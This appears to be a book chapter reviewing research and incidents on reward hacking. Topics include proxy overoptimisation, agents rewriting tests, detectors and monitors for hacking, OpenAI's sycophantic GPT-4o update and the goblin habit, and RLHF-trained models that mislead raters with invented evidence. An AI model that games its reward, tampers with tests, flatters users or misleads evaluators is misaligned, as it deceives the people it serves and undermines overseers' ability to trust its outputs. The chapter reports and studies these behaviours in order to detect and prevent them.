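In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the best achievable gold score grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. This held even when random noise reversed a third of the proxy's training labels. The exact formula is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments covered only selecting or reweighting existing answers, not training a new model.

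A team knows K and M without any gold measure, so the theory is a step towards a usable limit. But nobody can read p directly from a dataset. A team can use the theory to estimate how much further it can optimise when it collects more data, but not where the peak lies to begin with.

### Sudden falls in the true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable systems exploit a faulty proxy more. They wrote nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured a separate "true reward" that represented the goal.

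In one traffic task, the goal was mainly to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller agents learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger agents instead stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car made no progress on their journey.

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell abruptly once agents reached a certain size, because the larger agents had switched to a different strategy. Extrapolating from smaller agents would not have predicted these abrupt falls. The usual check, whether the proxy correlates with the true reward, would not have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some in which agents did serious harm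 to the goal.

Some of these failures depend on how the researchers defined the goal. In the epidemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward also penalized the political harm of acting before the public saw a danger. The insulin agents lowered patients' medical risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only if the patient's main concern is cost. The traffic result doesn't have this weakness.

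Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes and found no similar effect. Their larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The kind of proxy may also matter. An agent has to discover the specific trick of stopping a car on a ramp, whereas a learned reward model has many small errors that any selection for high scores will exploit.

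Later research on language models suggests that exploitation of a faulty metric is linked to a model's ability and can change suddenly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models that reason before they answer with models that don't, using a deliberately faulty reward. The reasoning models exploited it sooner, but both kinds eventually did so almost all the time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training in simple grid worlds reliably raised the visible reward, while a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

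Hacking can also appear to go away before it succeeds. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models that learned programming in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. In about the first 10 training steps, they tried this and failed. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. To someone checking at step 20, the hacking would have seemed to be over. The pattern recurred in all five repetitions with each model.

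Researchers can forecast when hacking will become common if they already know the loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks. A model that hacked less often at the start did not necessarily reach that point later. The paper's simulator learned from ten runs of a small model how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. It then predicted the typical onset for a larger model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model.

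The simulator also helped choose an order of training problems that roughly doubled the time before the hack began. But it needs examples of the hack, labelled using a full set of correct tests, so it can't forecast a loophole that nobody has noticed.

### Distance as a warning

Outside an experiment, a team has no gold score, so it needs another warning sign. One candidate is how differently the optimised system behaves from one that people already trust. If the difference is large, the system may have left the conditions in which its proxy was reliable.

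Pan and colleagues tested whether faulty agents can be detected. For each task, they took a small agent that people had judged acceptable and compared its choices with those of a new agent in the same situations. Their detectors scored each new agent by either the average difference over a run or the range between the smallest and largest differences. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty agent scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

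| Task and fault in the proxy | Faulty agents | AUROC, average difference | AUROC, range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

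These detectors had seen no examples of hacking, so the test was fair for unfamiliar faults, but no detector worked on every task. The detector using the average difference did worse than guessing on the epidemic task, where the one using the range did well, and a team without the true reward couldn't have known which to use. The epidemic task also has only 42 pairs of faulty and acceptable agents, so reversing the order of one pair changes the result by more than two percentage points. Pan and colleagues left out agents whose quality was ambiguous, which made the task easier than a real one.

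For language models, KL divergence from the starting model is easy to compute during training, but it is hard to know what value should cause alarm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a threshold from one method would be wrong for the other. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the objection more general. A small change is enough to favour an exploit that the starting model already produces occasionally, and a large change may be harmless if the grader still scores the changed model's outputs accurately.

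Distance can still support a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the starting system's behaviour. If both rewards are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (proxy gain)²)

where D is another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2. If D is 10, the true gain is at least 0.13. If D is 20, the lower limit is −0.8, and improvement is no longer certain. A team could estimate r by having people check a sample of the starting system's outputs. However, a negative limit doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the starting system never produces. Liu and colleagues use the formula to guide training,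 so there is no rate of false alarms to report.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a related statistical signal that detects reward hacking during training. The researchers used it to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model, which then beat a model trained with the usual distance penalty. GPT-4, a language model, judged the comparison, so this success depends on another proxy.

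### Disagreement among reward models

When several reward models score the same answer, disagreement among them could warn that the answer exploits a weakness in one model, since the others should score it lower. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can never reveal an error that every model shares. If all the models overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are identical to those they would give an answer that really was that much better.

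The model of shared error that applies to dashboards applies here too. For J reward models, with a variance of C for the shared error and U for each model's own error,

variance of the average score's error = C + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

Suppose there are two panels of four models. In the first, C is 1 and U is 0.1, so disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance is 1.025. In the second, C is 0.1 and U is 1, so disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance is 0.35. The first panel has one-tenth the disagreement of the second but about three times the error variance.

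Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known. The reward models chose among up to 32 attempts by a small language model. Compared with single reward models, averaging the scores of a panel of five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. However, the language model was weak, and only 3% of its attempts were correct. Disagreement among reward models has a poorer record as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors.

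Even without knowing the right answers, researchers can detect some of the error that models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its opposite. If two models accept both, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. This test showed that most pairs of models share some error. It can't catch models that are consistently wrong, for instance by accepting a false claim and rejecting its opposite. The paper also presents a detector that ranks the remaining cases by how likely the agreement is to be false, but it did not work equally well on new kinds of data.

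### Testing the grader

A team can also test the grader on inputs for which the team already knows the correct result. Deng and colleagues did this when they labelled their programming data. One of their loopholes let a model write the function that would check its own code. The researchers ran each function on a placeholder solution that always returned 0 and on a correct reference solution. If the function passed the placeholder or rejected the reference, they counted the output as a hack, even when the model's own code worked.

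Graders of written answers have to be tested differently, because there is seldom a single correct answer to compare against. One approach is to change something that shouldn't affect the score, such as wording, and see whether the score changes. This might expose the kind of fault Wahi describes, in which a revised prompt led a system to use the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of its explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

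People can only vary the features they think of. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore trains one model, the Hacker, to search for answers that a reward model overrates. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activations. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for answers that look overrated.

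This broadens the search, but the Auditor still learns only from the exploits the Hacker finds. The important error rate is the share of other exploits the Auditor misses, which a test on the Hacker's own discoveries can't measure. Using the Auditor during training also puts it under optimisation pressure, so it is no longer an independent measure.

### Cheap classifiers

A classifier can learn from labelled examples to tell hacks from honest work. It can be small enough to check every output, which avoids the risk of missing a rare fault by checking only a random sample. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a classifier with 14 million parameters on a laptop, using Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at computing tasks. They estimate that checking an attempt with the classifier costs about a ten-thousandth as much as having a large language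 model read it.

The classifier caught 83% of hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that text, it caught 8.5%, and a new classifier trained only on actions and their results caught 23%.

If hacking were rare, most flags would be wrong. If 1% of attempts are hacks, the full classifier flags 5.8% of all attempts, and only about one flag in seven is correct. The share of attempts flagged may be more informative than any single flag. If hacking rises to 20%, that share rises to about 21%, which a team would notice even without knowing which flags were right. With the classifier that sees only actions, the same rise in hacking increases the share from 5.2% to 8.6%, and it would take hundreds of attempts to distinguish that increase from chance.

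These figures can be relied on only if new hacks resemble the old ones. Belenky and colleagues tested their classifier on new tasks but not on new kinds of hack, and the hacks came from agents told to cheat. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six statistical detectors for games, simulated robots and similar tasks. They report that 78.4% of flags were correct and that the detectors caught 81.7% of hacks. But they tuned the thresholds on the same expert-labelled set they used to measure these results, and two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, which a team looking for a hidden gap doesn't have.

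Reward hacking also covers very different kinds of behaviour. The instructions for AI judges in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, list behaviours including tampering with tests, deliberate underperformance and flattery of evaluators. A classifier trained on only one of these would need a separate test on the rest.

A useful detector must also raise the alarm before the hack dominates training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in six controlled runs. The detectors had access to the tasks, the model's outputs and the total proxy score, but not the records that established when hacking began. Two simple monitors of the model's reasoning gave no alarm in three of the runs, and access to the proxy score did not make them more accurate in the other three. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming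 agent, often recognised that hacking had occurred, but its estimates of when it began varied widely, and some came only after the shortcut had taken over.

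## Two faults in ChatGPT that people noticed before the metrics did

Most of the detectors in these experiments looked for a fault that researchers had already identified. OpenAI did not have that advantage when new versions of its chatbot, ChatGPT, developed faults twice in 2025. People noticed both faults in the chatbot's replies, while the company's metrics showed no sign of them. The first was *sycophancy*, which means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. The second was a tendency to mention goblins.

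### The checks before the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. For each update of the model, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a candidate and put the candidate through four kinds of check, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail on the April candidate, in a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

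| Check | What it covered | Result for the April candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced employees talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
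| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

A bad result in the main safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and for false statements, but mostly to track progress. None of the four checks measured sycophancy, although the company's published principles discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a suitable test in 2022.

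### Why the changes looked good

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

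A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while newer signals score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the newer signals have a share w of the total weight, the honest answer's advantage is

2 × (1 − w) − 3 × w = 2 − 5w

Suppose also that each of three changes adds 0.15 to w. The honest answer leads by 1.25 points after one change and by 0.5 after two. After all three, it trails by 0.25, so training now rewards flattery. A team that tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer score higher every time.

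OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its post describes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Sycophancy also doesn't always come from approval ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models. In two of them, training on people's preferences made the models less likely to give up correct answers under pressure from a user. In the third, the rate of giving up correct answers rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Excessive validation of users jumped earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The study covered a different kind of preference training from OpenAI's, so it doesn't refute the company's account. But it suggests that removing thumbs-up data would not be a general fix for sycophancy.

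The A/B test was poorly suited to finding flattery because OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train it. If people reward flattery, their ratings favor it in both training and testing. The test was therefore not an independent measure, even though it used new people and new conversations.

Users were also more likely to return each day to the winning candidate, which employees called HH. Bing had treated return visits as a sign of satisfaction, but people may also come back to a chatbot because they enjoy its praise. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, but it is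 a reason not to count every extra visit as a success.

### The launch and the rollback

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. If their account is right, the managers overruled a specific objection about sycophancy.

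OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and the release went wrong within days. The decision resembles surrogation, since OpenAI treated users' approval as if it were the help they needed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to all users, who soon complained of absurd flattery |
| 27 April | The company decided to withdraw the update and, late that night, changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation |
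| 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed explanation |

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People could see what was wrong with that answer without special training.

Detection was slower than the three days between release and withdrawal suggest. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among them. OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The company did not make a less validating model, GPT-5, the default until August.

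OpenAI had a warning in March, when its leaders received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show how much harm any one version did, but they do mean that a count starting on 24 April is too short.

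### How far OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders have little way to check how much weight the company now gives its testers, though they can more easily check the promise about sycophancy tests.

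OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported such tests three months later. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. That October, OpenAI added more test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts.

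OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, but it also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the published results, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognises. Tests on real conversations show that the improvement extended beyond the test questions, but they don't correct for errors that the grader makes in both settings.

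In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), working outside OpenAI, tested eight recent models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was sycophantic in about 54% of them and its GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose scenarios that were hard for another model. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4o, so the results don't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since 2025. But sycophancy persists in long conversations. Across all the models, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of single answers would have missed most of them.

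Pulipaka and colleagues also checked whether models acknowledged what users had shared about their feelings. A system prompt that told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in separate test conversations, the model ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings 15.5% of the time, up from 0.9% without the prompt. A dashboard with only a sycophancy score would have shown a large improvement. The trade-off was partly avoidable, since a prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth cut sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. An AI model judged all these conversations, and human raters agreed with each other only moderately, so small differences between models mean little.

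GPT-5's coldness soon became a commercial problem too. Some users disliked the model and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had added a test for flattery, but the incentive that had favoured HH remained. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the model's remaining users protested, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

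There is less evidence on OpenAI's promise to announce updates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same OpenAI service for software developers twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. That promise concerned ChatGPT, so the finding doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. But it means outside auditors cannot rely on an old result unless they know whether the model has changed.

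### Counting goblins

The second fault was much less serious, and OpenAI investigated it in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Employees began to check the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check.

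They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were, and the number of goblins "did not look especially alarming" at the time. OpenAI did not find the cause until months later.

In March 2026, the company released GPT-5.4, and both users and employees noticed many more creatures. This time, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per reply was therefore

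(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it. If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but did not mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for something in training that encouraged them. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave the outputs with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.

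This comparison is stronger evidence that the reward was responsible than that it favoured the word "goblin" itself. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be livelier in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. A stricter test would replace "goblin" with a plainer word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test. Either explanation would make goblins more common, but filtering out the word would solve less of the problem if the reward favoured whimsy in general.

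### How the habit spread

OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without it. To see why, the company tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The absolute increases could still have been very different, since a rise from 1% to 5% of Nerdy outputs and a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% of the others would both be fivefold. But most replies came from other personalities, so even a small increase there reached many more people.

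Developers sometimes train a model to imitate outputs from earlier reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen the habit. Playful outputs that mentioned goblins earned high rewards, some of them became training examples, and imitating those examples made the model mention goblins more often. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

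An experiment inspired by the goblins supports part of this explanation. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins under particular system prompts and measured how far the habit spread to other prompts. Averaged over three training prompts, the rate of goblin mentions was 63.5 percentage points higher under the prompt used in training than under the others, so the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. When the models had first been trained in the same habit without any special prompt, the difference fell to 4.8 points. Goblins in ordinary training examples might have had a similar effect on OpenAI's models, so that later training for one personality affected every personality.

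Unlike in OpenAI's case, the models in this experiment learned by imitation, not from a reward, and every training example contained the word. Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the habit by penalising changes in how the model behaves without a special prompt. In one model trained under a generic prompt, this cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. A developer could use such a penalty without knowing which word to look for.

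OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed this at once. OpenAI could not quickly undo the training, so it added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbade the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless they were clearly relevant.

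About five months passed between the first count and the published explanation. The delay did little direct harm because a stray mention of a goblin is at worst annoying. For OpenAI, the more important finding was that a reward meant for one personality had affected the others, and a more harmful habit might have spread in the same way.

Verbal quirks can also be symptoms of another problem. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." Someone counting swear words might therefore be able to tell when a model was stuck.

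### How much weight to give unease

People noticed GPT-4o's fault before launch, but managers overruled them. Many readers concluded that OpenAI should have trusted its testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on the company's explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that the "biggest miss" was OpenAI's decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. In the goblin case, nobody had a metric they could use to overrule people until a researcher suggested which words to count.

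Releasing the GPT-4o update despite testers' unease was a mistake, but one case can't show how reliable testers are. The update became famous because the testers were right. If they had felt the same unease about an update that turned out well, few people outside the company would have heard about their concerns. No AI developer appears to have published how often its testers' unease proves unfounded.

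Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault and testers object to 60% of the faulty ones. The chance that an objection is correct then depends heavily on the missing number, which is how often testers object to sound updates.

| Share of sound updates that testers object to | Chance that an objection is correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% |

In the last row, testers object equally often to good and bad updates, so the company learns nothing from an objection. There are some signs that unease is common. The newsletter Interconnects said the GPT-4o update was far from the first recent release with "weird vibes". New models nearly always differ in tone from old ones, and people can mistake unfamiliarity for a fault.

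Even after a release, it can be hard to tell whether users' unease was justified. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter ran five tests in response to complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, and the results did not support the complaints. But five tests are too few to settle the question, since a model that was sycophantic in 27% of such tests would still have about a 20% chance of passing all five. The dislike of GPT-5 is also hard to interpret. Some users felt that something was wrong with it, although specialists at Stanford University judged it safer than GPT-4o for people with mental health problems. Yet coldness can also be a real fault, as the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues show.

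Automated measurement can be better than human judgement at some tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for factual errors, it compared an automated fact-checker with people who assessed the same claims. They agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI's researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the fact-checker tended to identify more errors correctly than the people had. A tester's impression should therefore carry less weight on a question of fact than on a question of tone.

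Still, unease doesn't have to be right most of the time to justify a delay. Suppose that a pause would give the company time to find and fix a fault. The pause is worthwhile if

(chance that the objection is correct) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the pause)

If the chance of a fault is 18%, waiting is justified when the fault would do at least about 5.5 times as much harm as the delay. Pausing an update to a product that already works for a week or two does fairly little harm, while a serious fault would reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI therefore had good reason to wait, even if its testers were often wrong. The same calculation gives much less support for cancelling an update based only on a feeling.

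The company could have used the pause to make the testers' impression more precise. Testers who found HH too eager to validate people could have collected examples, and other reviewers could then have compared its replies with the older model's without knowing which model wrote which. This would have measured flattery directly, using a test that the model had not been trained to do well on. The goblin investigation worked in roughly this way. A researcher had a hunch about which words to look for, but it took a count to show that they clustered in one personality and a comparison of rewards to connect them to training.

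The hunch was necessary because a single goblin in one answer is not a fault, and a reviewer may reasonably find it charming. Reviewers who judge each answer on its own will never raise an alarm, however many answers they review, because noticing the pattern requires remembering earlier ones. Flattery is easier to recognise in one conversation, at least for a reader who is not the person being flattered.

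Anyone who read enough of ChatGPT's ordinary output could see both faults. But a plausible answer with a mistake in its reasoning may not make readers uneasy, and training on human approval can make such mistakes harder for raters to catch.

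## When the reviewers' approval is itself the metric

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model that had learned from people's choices between short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The evaluators saw the hand from only one angle, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out, so having more people watch the same video would not have helped.

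A rater who has a few minutes to check a long answer also sees only part of what matters.

### Wrong answers that raters accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's approval, makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with answer keys, so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date.

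In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long text and argued for its answer. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The study's 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the text and three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

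Wen and colleagues trained the models with automated rewards, not these raters' verdicts. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One, specific to the task, had learned from other people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other, a general one, had learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This crude rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63).

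| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

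The rise in approval is easier to understand as a formula:

approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that raters approve. About half of the answers in the reading task were correct both before and after training. Raters recognised 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% after, so f rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With nothing else changed, that would raise approval by about 12 points. The actual rise with the general reward model was 9.4 points, so the extra wrong answers that raters approved are enough to explain all of it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model, themselves included, have the same weakness.

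The raters were as careful with the trained model as with the earlier version. They used the full three minutes with both versions of the reading model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three cases, at least 71% of raters made more errors with the trained model.

### What made the answers convincing

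The raters' written reasons help explain the change. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, the invented evidence fitted the conclusion, and the errors in reasoning were subtler. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

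The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which many wrong programs now passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, yet raters rejected it because its clearer structure made the error easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

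Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Other researchers had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% with this method on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained for approval, even the best version of the probe did little better than guessing. A detector's success on planted misbehaviour therefore did not predict whether it would catch errors that nobody had planted.

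### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program for the reading task cut each text to 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the text at all. When a model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the model has little to learn except how to sound right. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

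They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full text. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

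The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts too. They withheld the text from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

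The critics are more persuasive about ordinary training. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions about a text it hadn't seen, so the 24-point rise in accepted errors is a poor estimate for other systems. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, and their findings don't change the original result that people accepted more wrong answers from a model trained for approval. They also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' ratings, a description that fits ChatGPT's flattery.

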